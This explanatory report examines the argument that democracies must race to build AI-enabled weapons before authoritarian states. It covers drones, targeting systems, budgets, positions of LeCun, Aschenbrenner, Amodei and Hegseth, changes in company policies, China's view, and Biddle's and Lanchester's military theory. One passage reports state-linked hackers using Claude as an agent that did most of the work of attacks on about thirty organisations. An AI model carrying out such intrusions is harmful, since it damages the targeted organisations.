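# Do AI-enabled weapons favour good or bad actors? The case for getting better technology first

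## What are AI-enabled weapons, and who counts as a good or bad actor?

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a system that directs weapons, that uses artificial intelligence for tasks such as finding targets, steering, planning an operation or breaking into computers. Simple versions have existed since the 1980s. The war in Ukraine and rapid progress in commercial AI have since made them a central subject of defence policy, especially in the United States and China.

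Many officials, AI company leaders and researchers hold that AI will decide military power, and that democracies must develop it fast so that authoritarian states do not gain military superiority first. This claim, which this report calls the race argument, also assumes that people can tell good actors from bad ones, and that the good actors will still be good when the weapons are ready.

### Four kinds of weapon

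The most familiar AI-enabled weapon is a drone that does some of its own flying or aiming. A soldier flies an ordinary attack drone in Ukraine by radio while watching its video feed. Jamming can cut that link, so some drones carry software that locks on to a target the soldier has picked and steers the last stretch unaided. An autonomous weapon goes further, selecting and attacking targets without a human deciding on each attack. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) write in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. But in October 2025, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that soldiers still controlled most of the tens of thousands of drones at the front remotely.

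Machines have had more freedom in air defence, and for longer. A US Navy warship has an automated mode that its crew can switch on when missiles come in too fast for people to respond. The system then detects and shoots down threats by itself. Crews have seldom relied on such modes in combat. There have been accidents in air defence, including in 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

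A second kind of system proposes targets to commanders but does not strike them. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies. It combines satellite pictures, drone video and other sensor reports on one screen, marks objects that look like targets and helps staff match them with a unit that can strike. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) asks for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion network in its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). A human officer approves each strike, but how much the officer really decides depends on how much time they have and whether they can see the evidence behind the suggestion.

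The third kind of AI-enabled weapon is an AI agent that attacks computer networks. An agent is a program that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a handful of decision points. The Pentagon also wants more automation in this area. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes a $500 million request that is partly to support cyber operations.

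The last category is general-purpose models, the kind behind commercial chatbots, which staffs use for planning, intelligence summaries and weapons research. Palantir supplies language models to militaries worldwide, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. These models influence a war only through people, who read the output and decide what to do with it, so the models' effect is hard to trace.

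All four kinds are in use in 2026, and in most cases a person still chooses or approves the target. No firm rule guarantees that this will last. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers commonly say they want humans "in the loop", but that this is not official US policy. The 2012 Pentagon directive that his team wrote asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which allows a weapon to pick its own targets if commanders have judged beforehand that it may.

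### Why a lead in civilian AI counts as a military lead

Governments paid for and controlled the first nuclear weapons and spy satellites, but frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, come from companies that sell them to office workers and programmers. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, described AI as the first technology with such deep security uses in which government had played very little part.

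The same AI model can serve commercial and military customers. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's, and one that summarises contracts can summarise intercepted messages. The Department of War wants $6.8 billion to fit AI, some of it commercially available, into its platforms and daily work. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain both economic and military benefits.

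AI could also shift military power more slowly, through the economy, as Scharre describes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In 1790 Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures and China about a third. By 1900, after industrialisation, Europe produced 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land surface. Few of the inventions behind that shift began as weapons. If AI raises productivity in a similar way, the countries that adopt it early could afford stronger armed forces, regardless of how much they spend on military AI. But the industrial shift took more than a century, and the race argument usually concerns the next few years.

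Arguments about the value of a technological lead often refer to compute and diffusion. *Compute* is the computing power, mainly from advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the United States has a massive advantage in compute. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its first holders to others. Arbel and Tokson recount that OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

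A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting victory in an AI race would require conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or forcing it to submit permanently with a credible threat of annihilation. Someone who says that America must "win" may mean that it needs this kind of advantage, or only that its forces should have an edge in the next war. These two claims require very different evidence.

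### Whom the argument calls good and bad

In most versions of the argument, the good actors are democracies, above all the United States and its allies. (The two groups do not match exactly, since Saudi Arabia buys American weapons but is not a democracy.) Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* makes the case in these terms. *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (Siddarth, 2023), a review of the book, quotes its warning that unless democracies lead in AI together they risk "a creeping tide of techno-authoritarianism". Transformer quotes Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, saying more bluntly that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will.

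China's government is therefore the first of the bad actors, and Russia's is the second. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists both countries with Iran and North Korea as "increasingly aligned adversaries". Terrorists and criminals come after the states. Nobody expects them to build a frontier model, but people worry that they may get hold of what others have built. Criminal groups can take up a new weapon quickly, as they have with drones. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They add that so far human skill, not AI, has passed from war zones to such groups.

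The labels "good" and "bad" reflect real differences. A government that faces elections, courts and a free press has to answer for what its forces do in ways that the governments in Beijing and Moscow do not. But calling a country good or bad can leave out a good deal.

Weapons can outlast the governments that buy them. In the 1970s the United States sold F-14 fighters, then among the best in the world, to the Shah of Iran, a close ally. After the 1979 revolution the jets belonged to the Islamic Republic, which is now on the Senate committee's list. A government's character can also change from within. Siddarth faults *Four Battlegrounds* for saying too little about how democracies should govern AI at home at a time of democratic backsliding.

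Democracies also fight unjust wars. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that inspectors never found, and Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, called the invasion illegal. Scharre's own example of industrial Europe supports the same point. Britain and France had elected parliaments, but they also had the two largest overseas empires, and their better guns helped them conquer the people who lived there.

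Rival governments can make the race argument too. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". He went on to say, though this is less often quoted, that it would be very undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. A Chinese planner who regards the United States as the aggressive power can also conclude that their own country must get better technology first, and will see faster American development as a reason to speed up. Calling one side good and the other bad is therefore not enough to settle the argument. Anyone who uses these labels also has to say what a particular government would do with the weapon, and what would stop it from doing worse.

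### Arms race or adoption competition?

People on both sides of the debate speak of an "AI arms race", but the term has a narrower meaning in political science. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre uses a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace. Under this definition, an arms race occurs when rivalry causes two or more states of roughly comparable strength, whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other, to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace considers growth of 4 to 5% a year after inflation normal, whereas in an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 25%. The battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War meets this definition.

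Scharre accepts that the United States and China are comparable, interdependent rivals, but he thinks military AI fails the test on spending. Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, counted $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's fiscal 2020 budget, or 0.7% of the total. In his October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre put the share at about 1% and said that officials who call AI their top priority are spending the money on fighter jets.

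That figure may no longer hold. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* reported that the fiscal 2026 budget request was the first with a separate line for autonomy, and the 2027 request is much larger.

| Budget | What the figure counts | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research and development | $5bn | 0.7% |
| 2026 request | Autonomous systems | $13.4bn | 1.3% |
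| 2027 request, in full | AI and joint command networks | $58.5bn | 4.0% |
| 2027 request, in full | The same, plus autonomous and remotely operated systems | $112.5bn | 7.8% |
| 2027 request, regular budget only | AI and joint command networks | $10–12bn | about 1% |

The rows count different things, so they show the scale of the change but not an exact trend. The last row matters most. According to the Department of War, $46 billion of the AI money, for government-owned computing infrastructure, depends on a separate $350 billion package that Congress has not passed. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to increase funding for its autonomous warfare group from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a single year. But MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reported that the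 House committee's bill gives the group only $1 billion, and its *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported that the Senate's gives it an additional $3 billion. Scharre's 1% is therefore still about right for the regular budget, but far too low for what the administration wants.

The AI share is an odd measure because software costs little compared with ships and aircraft. An essay from the think tank CEPA also raises the question of how to measure who is ahead. Wallace's own test concerns total military spending, where the situation has changed since 2021. By the Department of War's figures, the American defence budget grew 17% from 2025 to 2026, before inflation, which crosses Wallace's threshold. It would grow another 44% in 2027 with the extra package and about 9% without it. China's government announced a rise of 7.2% for 2025, which does not cross the threshold,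 at least on official numbers.

Scharre's main objection would hold even if the budget figures went against him. He calls the contest an "adoption competition". He told 80,000 Hours that leading American laboratories may be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but that the US military is at least five years behind the laboratories and perhaps ten, so a one-year advantage "means nothing". But the advantage in the field also depends on the Chinese military's delay. If both armed forces took six years to adopt a new model, a one-year American lead in the laboratory would still be a one-year lead in the field. If the Americans took six years and the Chinese four, the Americans would be a year behind.

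Nobody has measured those delays well, and Scharre says it is unclear which side adopts faster. According to 80,000 Hours, Sullivan worries that Pentagon bureaucracy slows adoption and that China's army may be better placed. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains that procurement is slow and that battlefield lessons reach American training late and incompletely. The objection is strongest for drones, vehicles and command systems, which need factories, training and new tactics, and weakest for cyberattacks, where Scharre expects the fastest adoption. A new model can be used in a cyberattack without building a factory, and a lead of a few months in the laboratory could matter at once.

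## What is the argument for getting there first?

Scharre's objection about slow adoption concerns AI that armed forces can buy today. Most people who want democracies to hurry are thinking of more powerful AI that could do the work of entire weapons laboratories and planning staffs, perhaps within a few years. Their argument depends on five premises, which few of them state together.

1. Superior AI decides military outcomes. Much better AI would give a country better drones, hackers and strategists, and would shorten the time it needs to invent the next weapon.
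2. The first to lead can keep the lead. Developers already use AI to build better AI, so a country that is ahead may also improve faster than those behind it.
3. Rivals will build it whatever we do. The prize is too large for China to pass up, and nobody could be sure that a rival who promised to stop had really stopped.
4. Authoritarian states would do far more harm with it. A dictator depends on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines would not refuse.
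5. Democracies will keep it, and themselves, under control. Their engineers will make the AI do what its makers intend, and their courts, parliaments and voters will stop leaders from turning it on their own people.

### How the conclusion follows

The argument is that a democracy should hurry to develop AI-enabled weapons because, if it holds back, its rivals will carry on and one of them will take the lead. An authoritarian government with that lead would win wars, keep its advantage, and use it to dominate other countries and its own citizens. A democracy that got there first would have the same power but use it with more restraint.

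This reasoning weighs one risk against another. Let *p* be the amount by which racing lowers the chance that an authoritarian state ends up in front, and *H* the extra harm that such a state would do. Let *q* be the amount by which racing raises the chance of a disaster with the AI itself, such as losing control of it, and *C* the harm of that disaster. Racing is the better choice if

*p* × *H* > *q* × *C*

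Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing cuts the chance of an authoritarian lead from 30% to 10% but adds two percentage points to the chance of disaster. Racing is then the better choice unless the disaster would be more than ten times as bad as the authoritarian lead. If racing instead adds 20 points, it is the better choice only if the disaster would be less bad than the authoritarian lead. People who agree about China can therefore disagree about whether to race if they differ on how hard AI is to control.

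The argument fails if any one of four of its premises is false. Better AI must win wars, or a rival's lead would be no military threat. Rivals must be set to continue even if the democracy stops, or restraint would keep them from the lead just as well and more cheaply. Authoritarian states must be likely to do more harm than democracies, or it would not matter who leads. Finally, someone must be able to control the AI, or it would not matter who builds it first.

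The lasting lead is the only part of the argument that can be dropped. Without it, the argument becomes the ordinary case for good defence equipment, which is that a country should keep level with its rivals and catch up if it falls behind. That may justify a larger defence budget, but it hardly justifies taking serious risks with a technology that nobody fully understands.

The claim that a lead would last is also in some tension with the claim that rivals cannot be stopped. Together they require China to be strong enough to take the lead if America pauses, but too weak to catch up if America does not. Both can be true if the gap is small and about to widen quickly. The case for racing then depends on how long the lead is and how fast it will grow, which are mostly empirical questions.

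### Four versions

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, summed up the argument to Wired in December 2023: "It's my good AI against your bad AI." He wanted open research to keep the good AI ahead. When a developer releases a model openly, anyone can download and change it, so outsiders can find its faults and build on it. LeCun opposed restricting access to AI for security reasons. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, he called the concentration of power in companies' proprietary systems a much bigger danger than everything else. On this view, the good actors are scientists, businesses and ordinary users, who have to stay ahead through numbers and talent because hostile people can download the same models.

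Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, made this a national argument in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024). He predicted that the world would settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part, so the standard should be American. Open release can speed up the good side's work, but it also gives the results to everyone else. Days before Clegg's article, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on an older version of Llama, Meta's open model.

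Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion about openness. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he urged the United States to lock down its AI laboratories. He argued that China could steal the algorithms and could build the data centres, having added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

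Aschenbrenner writes about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, and his main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours, and 292 of its people died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to do a century of military invention in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in AI would mean a lead of at least 20 or 30 years in weapons, about the same as the coalition's.

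The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends entirely on the rate of invention, which Aschenbrenner assumes. He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress. He also relies on robot factories, which do not yet exist, to manufacture the new weapons.

He trusts democracies because they can experiment and correct their mistakes, not because he assumes American virtue, and he says that he does not know what the right values are. Nobody could correct a dictator whose soldiers and police were perfectly obedient machines. He writes that past dictatorships all ended, but that superintelligence could remove nearly everything that used to end them.

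Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure it could control its AI, whereas a country two months ahead would not dare. He thinks hopes for a treaty are "fanciful" while the race is close, because a few months of cheating could win the race. Once American victory was certain, the United States would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs, if China accepted limits on dangerous uses.

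This form of the argument is the most persuasive to anyone who worries about losing control of AI, but a government would find it hard to act on. Leaders would have to know how far ahead they were, and then give up part of that lead during a contest they believed would decide everything. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach checked the essay series against later events and found its forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

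Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the argument in three essays, with more conditions each time. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as a stick and a share in the benefits of AI as a carrot. Amodei hoped it could turn even a temporary lead into a lasting one, an "eternal 1991". He conceded that he saw no strong reason why AI should favour democracy by itself, since it can help both sides and is especially good for propaganda and surveillance. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy goes against America's own security interests, mainly because nobody knows how to control the AI the coalition would be hurrying to build.

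In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei compared a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He doubted that even nuclear weapons would reliably protect the weaker side, and feared that whoever was ahead could use each generation of AI to build the next and become very hard to catch. He listed China's Communist Party first among those who might abuse such power, followed by democracies with strong AI, and he included AI companies too. He wrote that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He was less categorical about fully autonomous weapons, which can help to defend a country like Ukraine but could also let a handful of people command an army without anyone else's cooperation.

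In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He imagined a data centre with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, of whom 10 million work on strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research and so on. Taken literally, the swordsmen comparison equates three years of AI progress with about five centuries of weapons development, many times the gap in Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War. It illustrates what Amodei expects and is not based on a calculation.

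The June essay also sets terms for joining the coalition. Members would share chips, defend one another and deny the technology to adversaries, but they would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards. Amodei wanted the United States to require outside testing of frontier models, give the government power to block a dangerous release, and ban the use of fully autonomous weapons at home. Three months after the essay, he was calling for a slowdown.

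Amodei argues that even if no state could conquer another, rulers with powerful AI could make themselves almost impossible to overthrow. He therefore wants the coalition of democracies to be strong enough not only to protect its members but also to contain autocracies and limit what they do to their own people. This aim gives the argument a humanitarian purpose that does not depend on anyone starting a war, but it also gives the governments in Beijing and Moscow good reason to fear the coalition, even if its members are peaceful.

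Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, kept the urgency but dropped most of the conditions. The Department of War (2026) issued his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* on 9 January 2026, along with two other memos. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the three memos as a wartime-speed agenda. Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". He tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.) He is asserting which side of the inequality above is larger without estimating either side.

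Hegseth therefore ordered the department to have the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and to make a supplier's ability to do this a main test in awarding contracts. A new board can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wants to remove obstacles in testing, certification, hiring and data sharing. One of seven priority projects is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it.

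Hegseth expects an open-ended race in which the advantage goes to whoever adopts each new model fastest. In the memo, he does not name a rival country, promise a lasting lead, or argue that America would use AI better than its adversaries would. His view is closer to Scharre's "adoption competition" than to Aschenbrenner's race to superintelligence, and it addresses the slow adoption that Scharre complains of. But 30 days is very little time to find out how a new model behaves in a military system, and Hegseth's willingness to accept imperfect alignment suggests that he knows this.

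### What each version asks for

The four versions lead to quite different policies, and some of them contradict each other.

| Version | Main demand | Rivals' access | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2023–24 | Open release | Same as everyone's | Many independent developers |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A long American lead | Secrets and models locked down | Spending part of the lead on safety work |
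| Amodei, June 2026 | A coalition of democracies | No advanced chips or chipmaking tools | Compulsory testing, limits on use at home |
| Hegseth, January 2026 | Fastest possible adoption | Not addressed | Existing law |

The sharpest practical disagreement is over chips. A few weeks before Hegseth's memo told US forces to race, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% cut. The sales give America's main rival some of the means to keep up. Amodei called the decision a "major mistake", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026). Supporters of such sales say that America wins if the world runs on American technology. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Amodei, likens that to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

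A coalition also has to decide who counts as a democracy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, describes a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies. The club would exclude Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but also India, the world's most populous democracy, because its ties to the United States are weaker. Amodei's coalition could admit any country that met its standards, whereas the stricter plan would select countries more for their usefulness to Washington than for how they govern themselves.

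### How companies changed their rules on military work

In 2018 Google's employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven Smart System. Google let the contract lapse. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised that Google would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* quotes him as defining weapons by their "principal purpose" of injuring people.

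Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google now judges weapons work case by case instead of banning it outright. It still promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and to check that the benefits of its work substantially outweigh the risks.

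OpenAI had moved earlier, deleting a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules in January 2024, as The Intercept reported at the time. That July its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote a newspaper article on how "democratic AI" could prevail over "authoritarian AI" (summarised in Ma (2024), *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). By October OpenAI (2024) was arguing that democracies should continue to take the lead in AI, and Google's executives used almost the same sentence three months later. OpenAI's rules still forbade anyone to develop weapons with its technology. Six weeks after OpenAI's October statement, Anduril (2024), a maker of drones and other weapons, announced a partnership with OpenAI that Altman said would help to protect American military personnel.

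OpenAI now has an agreement with the Department of War. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists three uses the contract rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. In principles published with it, OpenAI says that democracies should not go without tools their adversaries use, but also warns that powerful AI in any government's hands could concentrate power.

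These limits are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's memo. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract within 180 days, and told the department to use models free from company rules that restrict lawful military work. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them, but it requires senior officials to review them and designers to leave commanders and operators room for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A company that refuses to let its model direct any autonomous weapon may therefore be refusing something lawful. If the department enforces the memo strictly, companies will have to drop such limits or lose the work. The fifth premise would then depend on the law and the government's own restraint, without the extra check of a supplier that can refuse.

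Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies in November 2024. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* pointed out that this departed from Meta's own acceptable use policy. Meta has since extended access to allied countries and is working with Anduril on wearable equipment for soldiers, according to its *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025). When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about the misuse of AI in January 2026, critics pointed to the company's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, as The Decoder reported. Amodei answered with the race argument, that democracies need the technology to resist autocracies. In late February the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon moved to end the contract. Anthropic had tightened its rules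 on customers in 2025. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that it had become the only frontier AI company to refuse service to firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by companies based in China or another restricted region. Anthropic later argued in a paper about the year 2028 that democracies should lead in AI.

It is hard to tell how much the argument caused these changes. Defence contracts bring in money, and Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google's change came only weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration. But the companies also had to convince their staff. Google had left Project Maven under pressure from its employees, and "democracies should lead" gives such employees a moral reason to accept military work, which revenue does not.

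### China's version of the argument

Chinese officials and military officers reason in much the same way, but they see the United States as the dangerous power. In its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, China's State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and said the major developed countries were treating it as a matter of national security. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

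The Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper makes the military case. It predicted "intelligent warfare" and admitted that the People's Liberation Army still lagged far behind the world's leading forces. It also warned of technological surprise and a growing generation gap in weapons, and accused the United States of provoking competition among the major powers. Elsa Kania's study *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who then ran the Chinese military's science and technology commission, as saying more bluntly that those who do not disrupt will be disrupted. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up its development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

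Beijing's diplomatic position is that no country should dominate AI. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, a description that fairly fits Amodei's coalition as seen from outside. Americans who make the race argument do not believe that China would show the restraint it urges on others if it were ahead. Chhabra, who speaks for Anthropic on national security, told the Senate that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance".

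The Chinese version of the argument also holds that AI will decide wars and that the other side will build it regardless. Hegseth's memo, which commits the United States to "Military AI Dominance", gives Chinese planners evidence for the second point. They fear American hegemony rather than dictatorship, and they rely on the Party's control of the army, rather than on courts and elections, as the safeguard. The white paper's case also doesn't require the assumption that the first to lead can keep the lead. The white paper described China as behind, and a country that is behind has reason to hurry even if it only wants to catch up.

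## Does the side with better technology win wars?

The first premise of the race argument is that superior AI decides military outcomes. Aschenbrenner's example was the coalition's quick victory over Iraq, with few losses, in the 1991 Gulf War. Vietnam and Afghanistan are counterexamples. American forces had far better aircraft, sensors and firepower in both wars, but both ended with their enemies in power. Military analysts have long tried to explain why the results differ, mostly by studying land battles.

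### How armies use their weapons

The best-known explanation comes from Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, who argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces, which he calls force employment, matters more than how many weapons it has or how advanced they are. By 1914, artillery and machine guns could kill almost anyone who moved in the open. Every improvement since has extended the distance at which a visible soldier is likely to die, so an army must avoid being a target if it wants to take or hold ground.

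By 1918 the armies on the Western Front had worked out how to do this, using methods Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out and move between cover in small groups, with junior leaders choosing the route. While one group moves, others fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft make up for one another's weaknesses, which soldiers call combined arms. Defenders build their positions in depth and keep reserves behind them, so that a breakthrough at one point does not collapse the whole front. These methods require long training and commanders who trust sergeants to act alone, which some governments are reluctant to allow.

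The theory predicts that a better weapon will do severe damage to troops who bunch together in the open, but much less to troops who hide and disperse well. A technical lead would therefore give surprisingly little advantage against a skilled army.

Biddle first tested this on three operations. In March 1918 the Germans broke through the British lines on the Somme with few tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers, because they used the new tactics and the British defences were shallow. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with massed tanks, heavy air support and far more men, but failed against a deep, well-hidden German defence. The third case was the Gulf War. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, points out that all three seemed likely to support the theories he was arguing against.

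Biddle then turned to three databases of wars, battles and weapons. Population, military spending and troop numbers predicted the winner little better than chance, and the relative sophistication of the two sides' weapons was only weakly related to the result. The data contradicted most of the testable predictions of theories based on numbers or technology, and wholly or mostly supported most of those of his own theory. But no database recorded how armies had used their forces, so he had to test that part of his theory indirectly, for instance by using an army's nationality as a proxy for its skill. Nationality is also correlated with many things besides skill, so the statistics are stronger evidence against the theories based on numbers or technology than for Biddle's own.

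Biddle's last test was a simulation of 73 Easting, a tank battle in the Iraqi desert in February 1991. When the simulated Iraqis fought as the real ones had, the Americans lost 2 armoured vehicles. When he corrected the Iraqis' tactics but left them their old tanks, the Americans lost about 48. Correcting only one mistake did not save the Iraqis, because the Americans' weapons let them exploit the rest. So technology mattered a good deal in the simulation, mainly because it made mistakes fatal.

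Daryl Press disputes this reading of the Gulf War. According to Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, a reply to four critics, Press thinks the coalition's technology and its skill were each enough to explain the result. If Press is right, a technological lead of 20 or 30 years can beat even a competent army. The simulation is some evidence against him, but it covers one battle, and an army that loses 48 vehicles instead of 2 may still win.

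Biddle's theory complicates the race argument because it implies that the value of a lead in AI depends on how well the enemy's forces hide, disperse and coordinate under fire. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how well its forces would do this.

### Quality against numbers

Skill does not always make up for numbers either. The Dupuy Institute, which studies past battles, lists eight cases in which better soldiers succeeded against an enemy whose weapons were at least as advanced. Two of them are Germany's campaigns against the Soviet Union and the Western Allies in the Second World War. Germany won many battles but lost both campaigns to enemies who had more men and built far more tanks and aircraft.

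During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much quality it takes to offset numbers. Suppose that one side has *A* units, each of which destroys enemy units at a rate *a*, and that the other side has *B* units with a rate *b*. If every unit can aim at any enemy unit, then

losses per minute on the first side = *b* × *B*

losses per minute on the second side = *a* × *A*

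These two equations imply that *a* × *A*² − *b* × *B*² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, the first side wins. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is Lanchester's square law. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

A force of 1,000 that faces 2,000 therefore needs four times the quality to draw, since 4 × 1,000² equals 1 × 2,000². With nine times the quality, it starts with a strength of 9 million against 4 million and has 5 million left when the last enemy unit falls. Dividing 5 million by 9 and taking the square root gives about 745 survivors.

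Lanchester also proposed a linear law, in which a force's strength is its quality times its numbers. It applies when soldiers fight one on one, as in a narrow pass, or when gunners fire blindly into an area, where a larger force gives them more targets to hit. The two laws give quite different results for the same armies.

| Quality of the smaller force (1,000 against 2,000) | Square law | Linear law |
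|---|---|---|
| Equal | Larger force wins, 1,732 left | Larger force wins, 1,000 left |
| 2 times | Larger force wins, 1,414 left | Draw |
| 4 times | Draw | Smaller force wins, 500 left |
| 9 times | Smaller force wins, 745 left | Smaller force wins, 778 left |

Real armies retreat long before the last unit falls, so these figures are only a guide to how quality and numbers trade off. They matter for AI because better software mostly improves the quality of weapons, while their number depends on factories. Greenwood's *What Military Revolution?* cites an estimate by RUSI, a British defence think tank, that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's ordinary piloted first-person-view (FPV) attack drones failed to reach their targets in 2024. If perfect AI guidance brought all of them to their targets, each drone would be 2.5 to 5 times as effective on average. Under the square law, an enemy could cancel that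 gain with 1.6 to 2.2 times as many drones.

Countries that are not rich can also produce drones in large numbers. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, notes that Ukraine, with the world's 57th largest economy, can make four million drones a year. Each month, a single Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000, while all of American industry makes 50,000 standard 155 mm artillery shells. According to *How to Lose the Drone War*, an article in Foreign Affairs, American companies probably could not produce anywhere near the 200,000 or so drones that Ukraine uses each month. Ukrainian factories depend heavily on Chinese motors, sensors and battery cells, according to Kasapoglu in *Ukraine's Drone War*.

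In a long war between the United States and China, the American advantage in AI would improve the quality of its forces, while China's manufacturing advantage would increase its numbers, which are squared in calculating fighting strength. That changes if AI also increases numbers, by running the factories or by letting one soldier control twenty drones instead of one. Aschenbrenner's robot factories are therefore close to the centre of his argument, although they first looked like a side issue.

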